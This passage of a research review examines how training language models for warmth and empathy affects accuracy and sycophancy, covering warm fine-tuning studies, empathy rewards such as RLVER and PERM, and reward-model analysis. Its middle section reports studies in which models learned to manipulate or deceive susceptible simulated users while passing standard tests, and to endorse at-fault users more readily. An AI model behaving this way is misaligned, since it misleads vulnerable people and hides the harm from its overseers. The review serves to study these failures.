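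### Checking whether warmth was the cause

Training can damage a model in ways unrelated to its tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations.

A general loss of capability doesn't seem to explain these results, because most of the models did about as well as before on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The exception was Llama-8b, the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, which makes a general weakening of safeguards unlikely.

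The warm models' replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against the originals' 877, and shorter replies might also contain more errors. Each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower, so the difference in length accounts for less than half a point. The warmth effect was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

The most important check was to train Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same ShareGPT conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. This suggests that training on these conversations does not by itself make the three models less accurate, but learning to be direct may also affect accuracy. If the conversations make the models less accurate and directness makes up for it, the cold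 models would look unharmed, and errors caused by the data would be wrongly attributed to warmth.

Finally, Ibrahim and colleagues prompted three original models to be warm, without further training. Accuracy often fell, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when users stated false beliefs, but the falls were smaller and less consistent than after training. The effect therefore does not require fine-tuning, although fine-tuning seems to strengthen it.

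Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm would have this effect. Companies may use more sophisticated training, and real users may rarely combine a personal disclosure with a factual question. On the other hand, the training data came from ordinary conversations, and the developers of companion chatbots may use more intimate ones. The test questions also had clear right answers, unlike most requests for personal advice, though the researchers found early evidence that warm models affirm users too readily when giving such advice.

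They suggest two causes. Warmth and honesty may often conflict in human conversations, and models then learn this pattern. Or the people who rate replies during earlier training may reward warmth over correctness. OpenAI suspected something similar when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, saying that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. Under either explanation, fine-tuning for warmth strengthens a link the model had already learned.

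A third possibility is that the rewriting changed the facts. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash edited medical replies to make them more empathetic. Modest edits preserved over 90% of the factual content. When told to make the replies extremely empathetic, the model kept the original facts but added many claims, and precision fell by 13 points. A check of 50 messages out of 3,667 could miss a small problem of this kind. If 2% of the rewritten replies had a serious error, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

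### Training on the same replies, unchanged

Shi and colleagues were responding to the 2025 preprint of Ibrahim and colleagues' study, which had tested cold training on only two models. They argue that such a study also needs a control in which models train on the same conversations with their tone unchanged. Without it, researchers can't separate the effect of warmth from that of distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the test tasks. ShareGPT consists largely of multi-turn conversations, whereas most of the test tasks are single questions that require one answer.

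Shi and colleagues rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions. One kept the original replies, and another had warm rewrites based on Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions. In the third, which they call adaptive, replies were direct for factual questions, firm for mistaken claims, professional for medical and other high-stakes topics, and warm for emotional requests. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version and tested them on 11 datasets. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, on the four sources of questions that both studies used. On MASK, the source of the disinformation questions, Shi and colleagues scored honesty by checking whether the model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

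| Test | Llama, original replies | Llama, warm | Qwen, original replies | Qwen, warm | DeepSeek, original replies | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| MASK (honesty) | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |

On the first three tests, the models lost an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 after training on the warm ones. Training on replies that had not been rewritten to sound warmer therefore produced a loss close to the 7.43 points that Ibrahim and colleagues reported. The honesty scores are harder to interpret because they changed by large amounts in both directions and come from only 125 questions.

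Warm training made the models sound more empathetic. GPT-4o scored their answers to mental health questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama's average score rose from 3.47 to 4.28 after warm training, but fell to 3.25 after training on the original replies. These scores measure expressed empathy as judged by a language model.

### Data that fits the task

If mismatched data caused the damage, better-matched data should prevent it. Shi and colleagues collected 4,803 examples from sources that resemble the tests, in areas including mathematics, logic, medicine, safety and counselling. GPT-4o wrote a warm reply and an adaptive reply to each example.

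The models trained entirely on warm replies now lost very little factual accuracy. Their scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA changed by no more than 3 points in any model. This is the strongest evidence that a model can learn a warm style without becoming much less accurate. The reason is less clear, because some examples came from the training portions of the same datasets as the tests, so the models had been trained on those formats. The dataset was also less than a third of the size of the ShareGPT one, and less training may do less damage. Shi and colleagues did not include a version with an unchanged tone here, although its absence is their main criticism of the earlier study.

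The same experiment provides evidence against warmth that the paper's title plays down. On MASK, the warm models were less honest than the original models in all three cases, by 23, 9 and 13 points, and less honest than the adaptive models by 15, 29 and 7 points. The warm and adaptive models had trained on replies to the same prompts, so a mismatch between the prompts and the tests can't explain the gaps between them. Adaptive models had also scored higher than warm ones on MASK after training on ShareGPT. The smallest gaps could be chance, but all six are in the same direction. Training a model to make every reply warm seems to make it less honest when it is under pressure to say something false, even where its factual recall is intact.

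Shi and colleagues' prompting experiments also give their argument mixed support. An instruction to be warm in every reply lowered Llama's score from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA. This involved no training, so distribution shift from fine-tuning can't have caused the drops. But the same instruction raised Llama's score on mathematical problems from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the instruction's detail helped the model organise its reasoning. It also had little effect on GPT-4o-mini's TruthfulQA and MedQA scores.

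Another prompt told the models to put accuracy first and be warm where appropriate. Compared with a plain instruction to be accurate and concise, it raised truthfulness, honesty and expressed empathy in both models. Llama's honesty score rose from 50% to 85% and its empathy score from 3.47 to 3.78. The fully warm prompt produced a much higher empathy score, 4.67, so the accuracy gains came with moderate rather than maximum warmth.

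### Emotional questions and an empathy reward

Shi and colleagues also looked for the extra errors that Ibrahim and colleagues had found when users were sad. They made eight variants of each of 1,664 questions by adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after it, for a total of 13,312. They tested Llama and DeepSeek before training and after both kinds of task-matched training.

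Emotional sentences made all six versions more honest on MASK, by 5 to 24 points. They lowered accuracy on a set of medical reasoning problems in five of the six. The largest fall, from 43% to 29%, was in the original Llama, which sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. The warm Llama's accuracy fell only from 53% to 49%. So emotional messages can disrupt a model not trained to be warm, and these results don't show that warm training makes the problem worse. They also don't refute the earlier finding about sadness, because the models and most of the scoring methods were different.

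In a smaller experiment, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PERM's empathy-centred reward. Its expressed empathy rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its scores for factual recall and honesty each fell by about 6 points. Before training, 3.6% of its answers did not side with the user's stated opinion. Afterwards 3.1% did not, a difference of about five answers in 900. Rewarding empathy therefore did not correct the model's sycophancy, but the change is too small to show that the training made it worse.

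This was a single run with one model, and it lacked the kind of control that Shi and colleagues ask of others, such as the same training with a reward unrelated to empathy. The losses in recall and honesty could therefore come from the reward or from the training process.

### Why the two studies disagree

The simplest difference is model size. Shi and colleagues trained only models of about 8 billion parameters, while Ibrahim and colleagues used their cold control on three much larger ones. Among Ibrahim and colleagues' models, only the 8-billion-parameter one lost general knowledge. Shi and colleagues also trained for longer, showing each model about five times as many conversations in total. Their learning rate was twice the one Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models, so each adjustment was larger. Small models that train for longer may well forget more, whatever the tone of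 the replies.

The tests also differed, even when they shared a name. Ibrahim and colleagues let models answer in free text, where a model can hedge, flatter or leave out a correction. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA and required an exact match on TriviaQA. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, four of the five warm models did as well as the originals on multiple-choice questions, so this format may miss the errors that warmth causes.

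To measure sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues had users state false beliefs. Shi and colleagues used opinions on philosophy, politics and language research, where siding with the user isn't necessarily a factual error. Shi and colleagues' original models already sided with the user more than 93% of the time, so training them to sound warmer could not increase that rate by much.

Neither study shows that empathy makes models inaccurate. Shi and colleagues are right that, at least in small models, fine-tuning on poorly matched data can reduce accuracy by about as much as Ibrahim and colleagues attributed to warmth. But this doesn't explain why larger models became less accurate after warm training and stayed accurate after cold training on the same conversations. Both the data and the tone probably matter. A uniformly warm style can lead a model to avoid contradicting people or to give a more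 agreeable account. The size of this effect depends on the model, the examples and the amount of training.

A decisive experiment would train large and small models on the original, warm and cold versions of the same replies, then have them write free-text answers to prompts with and without a false belief stated by the user. It should also include current models, since the largest model in either study, GPT-4o, dates from 2024.

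### Training models to disagree warmly

Other studies suggest that the link between warmth and agreement is common but not universal. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 open models play characters who varied in agreeableness. In nine of them, more agreeable characters were significantly more sycophantic, with a correlation as high as 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. One of the other four was always sycophantic, whichever character it played, and another, GPT-OSS 20B, showed a moderate negative correlation (−0.475). The study involved no fine-tuning, so distribution shift from new training data can't explain the link. But agreeableness includes a tendency to go along with others, so some of this correlation is unsurprising.

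*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates behaviours that a single sycophancy score would combine, such as praising users and endorsing their errors. A model can call a question insightful and then correctly say that 18 − 12 is 6. If the user had suggested 5, the model could have been just as friendly while giving the right answer.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of this kind, such as replies from skilled therapists who disagree warmly, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried a version of the first idea. They rewrote users' messages to be more sceptical and confrontational, and the replies to be warm and calming without giving in. Four models trained on these exchanges sounded warmer than before and were better at refusing harmful requests. In most comparisons,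 they also refused such requests significantly more often than models trained on generic warm replies.

When Cheung and Yang changed only the users' messages, the models became safer but gained little or no warmth. Warm replies to difficult users seem to teach models warmth without compliance, which ordinary warm conversations rarely show. Cheung and Yang conclude that warmth and compliance are linked "through data, not through empathy itself". Their experiment supports this for harmful requests, but they did not test whether the models corrected users' factual errors. The models' MMLU scores also fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points.

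AI companies have reported both success and difficulty in making models warmer. According to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025 and said that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". The change was deliberately subtle, adding phrases such as "Good question", so the result is little evidence of how a model trained to sound like a close friend would behave.

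Anthropic tested whether its models could change course partway through older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 did so appropriately 37% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 10% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which users could find excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus. It interprets the results as a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. However, Opus did very well on a different test of sycophancy in long conversations, so the trade-off may apply only when a conversation has started badly.

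A later attempt focused on conversations where users press hardest for agreement. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all guidance conversations. Users pushed back more often about relationships, and Claude was more sycophantic when they did. Anthropic created artificial conversations with this kind of pressure, had Claude write two replies to each, and had another copy of Claude grade them against its written principles. The resulting model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Anthropic changed other things between the two models and does not claim that this training caused the improvement. It also didn't compare the models on warmth, so users may have found the new one less friendly.

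### Sounding warm and being felt to understand

None of this training targeted felt empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues' models learned to imitate warm sentences, and whether users felt understood did not affect the training. The preprint's title, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), described the models as empathetic, but the published title mentions only warmth, which better describes what the researchers changed.

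Shi and colleagues found that a measure of warmth can be a poor measure of empathy. They asked people to rate the empathy of different replies to the same question, then checked how often automatic measures agreed with those people about which of two replies was more empathetic. GPT-4o agreed 78% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 80%. The GPT-2 measure that Ibrahim and colleagues had used for warmth agreed only 31% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. It may still be a fair measure of friendly language, as its designers intended, but people won't necessarily find a model that scores well on it empathetic.

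Warmth is a narrower target than empathy because a reply can sound warm without referring to anything in particular, as the message to the three bereaved women did. People usually feel understood only if they believe the reply fits their own situation, and a plain sentence can sometimes convince them of this better than a warm one.

Fine-tuning on uniformly warm replies teaches a model to use the same manner for a question about a capital city and a message about a death. A reward based on felt empathy could discourage this, because someone who wants a fact may feel better understood by a model that simply provides it. But that reward could also make the model more likely to agree with false beliefs, because a user who holds one may feel most understood by a model that shares it. Ibrahim and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep the facts unchanged when it made each reply warmer, but a reward that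 depends only on how the user feels has no such constraint.

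## What models learn when users' reactions are the reward

Researchers have mainly used simulated users to test what models learn from rewards that depend on how users feel.

### A reward for improving someone's mood

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, used this approach to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, better at emotional support. Each of their 500 simulated users has a personality, a story about a recent problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. One might want someone to listen attentively, while another might want help to reflect on what they did. A second language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays all of them. Training repeats this loop:

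1. The simulated user describes the problem.
2. The model replies.
3. DeepSeek-V3 reasons about how the reply would make this user feel, adjusts an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the user's next message.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the conversation reaches its maximum length or the score falls to 0.
5. The final emotion score, divided by 100, becomes the reward.

The model's understanding of the user and the quality of its advice can affect the reward only through the simulated user's reaction.

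On 100 new scenarios, the model's average final score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%, and the model's mathematics and coding scores barely changed. These figures come from the best version, which had to write out its thoughts before each reply. Versions that replied without this step tended to settle on safe, generic lines such as "I'm here for you", perhaps because vague comfort rarely upsets anyone.

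DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so the model may have learned what pleases DeepSeek-V3's characters in particular. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later evaluated the released RLVER model on EQ-Bench3, a separate test of emotional intelligence that a language model marks. The RLVER model scored 61.8 out of 100, and the original Qwen model scored 60.1. The two tests measure somewhat different things, but a sixfold gain on one and a gain of less than two points on the other suggest that much of the improvement doesn't transfer.

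Wang, Ma and colleagues call their rewards "verifiable" because DeepSeek-V3 gives written reasons for each change in the score. The term comes from mathematics, where a program can compare an answer with the correct one. A researcher can read DeepSeek-V3's reasons but can't check them against a user's feelings, because there is no actual user. However, the team reports that the scores correlate strongly with an established questionnaire for clients in therapy.

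The model also praised users more often and made more use of a group of tactics that the team labels "deep empathy", while still rarely giving advice. These tactics include grasping a user's hidden intention, agreeing with the user's view and telling a story from the supporter's own life. A chatbot has no such life, so it has to invent these stories. The increase in "deep empathy" may therefore reflect better understanding, more agreement or more invention.

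The choice of simulated user made a large difference. In one comparison, the team trained a model with more reserved users, who responded well only if a reply addressed what they wanted. That model scored 66.4 on the original test, compared with 79.2 for the one trained with the standard users. It also did worse on a test with the reserved users, scoring 44.7 against 59.6. The team suggests that the reserved users gave the model too few positive reactions to learn from. However, the standard users sometimes responded well to general encouragement that missed their goal, so a developer who chooses the simulator with the best results may be choosing users who are easy to please.

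### Adding understanding to the reward

Wang, Zheng and colleagues think a reward based only on the user's reaction captures too little of empathy. PERM, their alternative, has the model write an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. GPT-4o-mini gives three scores, one for each phase of Barrett-Lennard's cycle:

- *Resonance*: whether the analysis identifies what the user feels, why, and what they need.
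- *Expression*: whether the reply conveys this understanding in a suitable and natural way.
- *Reception*: how supported the user would probably feel.

PERM converts each score to a scale from 0 to 1 and combines them with a harmonic mean:

r_emp = 3 / (1/r_res + 1/r_exp + 1/r_rec).

Suppose the woman who felt relieved and ashamed after her father's death receives a warm but generic message about grief. GPT-4o-mini might give it 0.75 for both expression and reception, but only 0.25 for resonance because the analysis missed her relief. The harmonic mean is 3/(1.33 + 1.33 + 4) = 0.45, while the ordinary mean would be 0.58.

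The harmonic mean also rewards the model more for raising a low score than for raising a high one by the same amount. If the resonance score rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward rises from 0.45 to 0.64. If the reception score rises from 0.75 to 1, the reward rises only to 0.47. An ordinary mean would reward both improvements equally, so the model would have less incentive to improve its understanding.

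PERM then subtracts a penalty set by an outside observer, also played by GPT-4o-mini, who marks the reply down if it is repetitive, inaccurate or too flattering. The observer gives a score *b* between 0 and 1, and the final reward is r_emp − 0.5(1 − *b*). If the message to the bereaved woman received an observer score of 0.5, its reward would fall from 0.45 to 0.20.

After training on 3,000 scenarios, the same Qwen model scored 66.6 on EQ-Bench3. The team then removed one part of the reward at a time.

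| Reward | Overall score (out of 100) | Depth of insight (out of 20) | Warmth (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PERM reward | 66.6 | 13.8 | 12.7 |
| Without resonance | 62.3 | 12.4 | 11.8 |
| Without expression | 66.2 | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Without reception | 65.6 | 13.4 | 11.7 |
| Without the observer's penalty | 64.9 | 13.4 | 13.1 |

Removing the score for understanding lowered overall performance by 4.3 points, whereas removing the user's predicted reaction lowered it by only 1.0. Without the observer's penalty, the model sounded warmer but did worse overall, which suggests that the penalty had stopped it from overdoing warmth. The smaller differences could be due to chance.

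In a study, 68 participants found PERM's replies more empathetic than the original model's in 62.5% of comparisons on one set of scenarios and 68.8% on another. They judged replies to prepared scenarios, so this is evidence about expressed empathy.

PERM's resonance score is closer to empathic accuracy than RLVER's emotion score is, but it still depends on how GPT-4o-mini interprets a short scenario. If GPT-4o-mini also failed to detect the woman's relief, it would give the mistaken analysis a high score. The reward also has no thorough check on honesty, which may matter given the losses Shi and colleagues found when they trained a model with it.

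### Users who reward harmful replies

Some users will approve of a reply that is bad for them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would learn to take advantage of this. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in several settings, including conversations that resembled therapy. The model had already gone through safety training and initially behaved well in almost all of these settings.

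When every user was willing to reward harmful behaviour, the model soon learned to manipulate or deceive them. The team then made only some users in the therapy-like setting susceptible, and included hints about users' personalities in the background information the model saw. The model learned to treat susceptible users harmfully and everyone else appropriately, even when only 2% of users were susceptible.

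Such a small group can have this effect because a model that can recognise the 2% can earn a higher reward from them while still giving the other 98% the replies they prefer. An average over all users would hardly reveal the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, any difference disappeared.

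The team tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training improved the models' scores on the standard tests but did little to change the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in one of them the trained model replaced an obvious deception with a subtler way of steering users.

This supports the argument that rewarding users' reactions can produce manipulation, but the researchers designed the conditions to allow it by writing the susceptible simulated users and deciding what those users would reward. They got similar results with larger models, of up to 27 billion parameters, but did not test any with real users. They think the finding matters as long as a small minority of real people would give this kind of feedback.

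### Changing only the mix of users

A model often can't tell what a user will reward. Owen's message about his quarrel with his sister, for instance, didn't show whether he wanted comfort or an honest opinion. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined what a model learns from users who privately want validation when it can't identify them. The model might still find a way to target them, or it might become more willing to endorse everyone.

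Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained the same Qwen model several times with RLVER's simulated users and varied only the share of validation-seekers, which was 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%. They classify 24.6% of RLVER's 500 user profiles as validation-seeking and describe these users as wanting to hear that they did nothing wrong. That description strictly fits 66 profiles, and the 24.6% apparently also includes 57 users who want praise for what they did.

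They tested the ten resulting models by having each reply to 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault and half not. Two language models from different families labelled the replies. A reply counted as endorsement only if it said the poster was not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. A warm message that accepted Owen's hurt but mentioned his broken promise would not count.

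To check these labels, two students who didn't know the hypothesis labelled 150 of the replies. Where the students agreed with each other, the language models' labels matched theirs at least 96% of the time.

The original Qwen model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault, and models trained without validation-seekers endorsed 34–36%. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, the endorsement rate rose by 3.1 points according to one judge and 4.4 according to the other.

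Asking for honesty made little difference. Some versions of the posts ended by asking the model to say directly if the poster was in the wrong. Across the six models trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11.1 points with this request and by 12.7 points without it. Zhang, Xie and colleagues estimate that the request reduced the rise by 13%, but the confidence interval runs from −18% to 34%, so they could not establish that it gave any protection. The original model had barely responded to such requests either.

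Two checks suggest that the mix of users caused the effect. Models trained with more validation-seekers had moved further from the original model, but the effect remained when the researchers compared models that had moved equally far. It also remained when they replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole conversation by a model that couldn't see the user's goal. Under this rating, models trained with 50% and 0% validation-seekers differed by 13.1 points, compared with 17.4 under the emotion score. However, the rating was not fully independent, because the rater could see how pleased the user sounded.

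### Worse judgement or a lower bar

A model might endorse more people at fault because it has become worse at recognising fault, or because it needs less reason to endorse anyone. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these possibilities. Let *H* be the share of posters not at fault whom the model endorses, and *F* the share of posters at fault whom it endorses. Then

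d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2,

where z converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. *Discrimination*, d′, is higher when the model treats the two groups more differently. The *criterion*, c, is lower when the model endorses people more readily.

The original model endorsed 61% of the posters who were not at fault and 34% of those who were at fault. Since z(0.61) ≈ 0.28 and z(0.34) ≈ −0.41, its discrimination was 0.28 + 0.41 = 0.69 and its criterion was −(0.28 − 0.41)/2 ≈ 0.07.

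Raising the share of validation-seekers from 0% to 50% lowered the criterion by 0.46 according to one judge and 0.69 according to the other. Discrimination rose slightly, by 0.12 and 0.06 respectively. Applying the first judge's figures to the original model gives a model that tells about 79% of the people not at fault, and 50% of those at fault, that they weren't in the wrong.

The trained model's endorsement would also be weaker evidence that someone was not at fault. The original model was 0.61/0.34 ≈ 1.8 times as likely to endorse someone not at fault as someone at fault. For the trained model, the ratio would be about 1.6. Someone in Owen's position would have slightly less reason to believe a reassuring reply, but he couldn't tell that from the reply itself.

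The verdicts come from Reddit readers who read only one side of each story, and some are probably wrong. Wrong verdicts would make every model look worse at recognising fault, but they can't easily explain why endorsement rose with the share of validation-seekers, since all the models answered the same posts.

### How a minority can set the bar

Averaging can explain why a minority of users changes how the model treats everyone. Suppose that people who are at fault give these rewards, which are invented:

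- Validation-seekers give 0.9 for endorsement and 0.2 for candour.
- Other users give 0.5 for endorsement and 0.6 for candour.

If a share *p* of users seek validation and the model can't tell which ones, endorsing everyone gets an average reward of 0.9*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*). Being candid with everyone gets 0.2*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*). The difference is 0.8*p* − 0.1, so endorsing everyone gets a higher reward once *p* exceeds 12.5%.

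| Share of validation-seekers | Endorse everyone | Be candid with everyone | Endorse only the validation-seekers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 12.5% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 24.6% (RLVER) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

With RLVER's mix of users, three-quarters would prefer candour, yet the model gets more reward by endorsing everyone than by being candid with everyone. This is because validation-seekers score endorsement 0.7 higher than candour, while the others score candour only 0.1 higher than endorsement. If both groups' preferences were equally strong, endorsing everyone would get more reward only if validation-seekers made up more than half of the users.

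The example predicts a sudden switch at 12.5%, but Zhang, Xie and colleagues found a gradual rise, as one would expect if different conversations switch at different points and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. The example also predicts that a model trained without validation-seekers would become more candid, which didn't happen. Perhaps the other simulated users had little preference either way. The models also rarely challenged anyone during training, so they had few chances to learn that some users would have liked it.

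In the training conversations, endorsement did spread as expected to users who had not come for it, rising from 71% to 92% among those who wanted reflection or analysis. A classifier correctly identified users' goals from their opening messages only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Telling the model what users want

The last column of the table suggests a solution, since a model that can identify who wants validation gets the most reward and can be candid with everyone else. Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested this by stating each user's goal during training. The models then endorsed at least 96% of the people who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed people with other goals less often than the original model did. Williams and colleagues had found the same targeting. It protected most people who wanted candour, but endorsement was no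 more closely related to fault than before.

Some companies want their models to work out such preferences for themselves. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), who built an AI companion, argue in *Echo-N1* that a single standard averaged over the population cannot guide training, because a reply that one person finds engaging may seem intrusive to another. Their system infers a user's personality and preferences from the conversation and judges replies from that user's point of view.

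Personalisation could avoid much of the harm from averaging, and it seems clearly better for matters of style. Someone who dislikes pet names shouldn't be called by them just because other users enjoy them. But whether Owen broke his promise doesn't depend on his personality. If the system infers that he wants to hear he was right and rewards replies that say so, better personalisation will make the model endorse him more reliably.

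### The same problem with human raters

Simulated users are not the only source of such a bias. Developers who train on predicted ratings usually get them from a reward model, which has learned from people's choices between pairs of replies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. For a given message, under the same idealised training as in Owen's case,

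odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average of e^(r/β) over agreeing replies) / (average of e^(r/β) over correcting replies).

Here *r* is a reply's predicted reward, and the averages cover the replies the original model might write. A smaller β means stronger training. When training is weak, the direction of the change depends only on whether agreeing or correcting replies have the higher average reward. In the averaging example, the difference between the two averages is 0.8*p* − 0.1.

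Under strong training, a few exceptional replies can reverse the result. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 0.5, while 90% of agreeing replies get 0.4 and 10% get 1.0. Agreement has the lower average, 0.46, so weak training makes it rarer. But if β is 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of agreement by about 15, because the few agreeing replies with a reward of 1.0 become much more likely. A developer who checks only average rewards could miss the problem.

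Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to the raters. If raters tend to choose replies that agree with a user's mistake over ones that correct it, a reward model that learns their preferences accurately will also favour agreement. Raters who don't share the mistake may still choose agreement because they find it kinder. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message rates the replies, because that person is more likely to hold the mistaken belief. They don't test this, but it matters for felt empathy, which only the person who wrote the message can report.

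To see how common the gap is, Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many messages containing a user's error, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward for roughly 30–40% of the messages. The researchers also tested generating several replies to a message and keeping the highest-scoring one. Generating more replies increased sycophancy on the messages where agreement scored higher on average and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

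Their proposed remedy subtracts just enough reward from agreement with false beliefs to stop training from increasing that agreement. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The remedy also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model may learn during training to agree in ways the detector misses. Zhang, Xie and colleagues tried their own penalties on endorsement, and the results varied between training runs.

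### Changes that standard tests miss

A developer might not notice that a model had become more willing to endorse people at fault. In the Qwen models that Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained, such endorsement rose by 6 to 25 points, but scores on a common set of sycophancy tests stayed within about 4 points of the original model's. EQ-Bench3 scores varied between training runs but didn't rise or fall with the share of validation-seekers. A measure of validation didn't rise, because it counted warmth as validation even when the reply also named the person's fault.

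The researchers then tested models that other teams had trained for empathy and released. Before testing, they registered a prediction that two of these would endorse at-fault posters who asked for honesty more often than their base models did. RLVER's model did, by 3 or 6 points depending on the judge. MINT-4B showed no increase according to one judge and a barely detectable one according to the other, so the prediction failed. Five of the six usable models showed an increase under both judges. The largest was in Kardia-R1, from 30% to 64% according to one judge. These models differ from their base models in many ways, so the comparison can't show that the mix of users caused the increase.

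*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) audited RLVER for a different weakness. It ran 480 conversations between several models and difficult simulated users, who might deny what had been said, become more hostile or demand unconditional validation. The RLVER-trained model had an average final score of 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size, and none of its conversations collapsed. It was also better at detecting hidden intentions.

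However, the audit found no significant difference in how well the two models tracked the simulated users' emotional states (*p* = 0.650), even though the trained model had become better at improving how those users felt. This resembles the gap between felt empathy and empathic accuracy, though S K and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about the model's internal understanding. A model may also track a user's feelings without showing it in a way the test can detect.

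### What simulated users leave out

All the training experiments used much smaller models than today's leading ones, and Zhang, Xie and colleagues ran most of theirs on a single model with 7 billion parameters. Their check with Llama-3.1-8B also found more endorsement, but endorsement also rose by 6 points in one of the Llama models trained without validation-seekers, so the mix of users explains only part of that result. A more capable model might recognise what users want from subtler signs. It would then have less reason to endorse everyone more readily and more opportunity to target the users who reward endorsement, but none of the experiments tested this.

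Simulated users can also be unrealistically cooperative. *ARGUS* (2026) found that, in tasks such as shopping, 48–61% of an AI agent's apparent successes with existing simulators came from conversations in which the simulated customer had broken its instructions. Some customers revealed important information too early or gave in when the agent struggled. A better simulator reduced the figure to 34%. A simulated user who cheers up too easily would give a model the same kind of undeserved reward, though the conversations in *ARGUS* were not emotional.

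Developers can give simulated users stricter instructions. *EIBench* (2026) has a simulated user track anger and trust, and tells it that one nice sentence should not change either much. A generic acknowledgement can move them by only a point or two, while a reply that addresses the user's actual concern can move them by three to five. This lowers the reward for the stock reply to the three bereaved women, provided the simulated user recognises what a stock reply has missed.

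Even a strict simulated user does not exist beyond the conversation. Owen might apologise to his sister the next morning or stop speaking to her, and either would show something about how good the chatbot's reply was. RLVER and PERM fix the reward before anything like that could happen.

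## What happens to people who use empathetic chatbots

Researchers who study real people can find out what happens after a conversation ends. The best evidence that people who feel understood tend to be better off comes from studies of human therapists.

### Empathy and recovery in psychotherapy

*Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) combined 82 samples with a total of 6,138 clients. The average correlation between a therapist's empathy and the client's outcome was .28, with a 95% confidence interval of .23 to .33. If the two measures are jointly normal, a client whose therapist scores above the median for empathy has about a 59% chance of an above-median outcome, compared with 41% for other clients. The correlation generally held across types of therapy and client problems, though its size varied considerably.

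Ratings of a therapist's empathy by clients, observers and therapists all predicted outcomes better than measures of empathic accuracy did. *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success* cites two meta-analyses in which patients' own ratings predicted success better than ratings by therapists or observers, although it calls the wider literature contradictory. Barrett-Lennard expected this of received empathy, and it is the strongest evidence for making perceived empathy the target. However, accuracy may have predicted outcomes less well partly because it is hard to measure reliably, which weakens its correlation with anything else.

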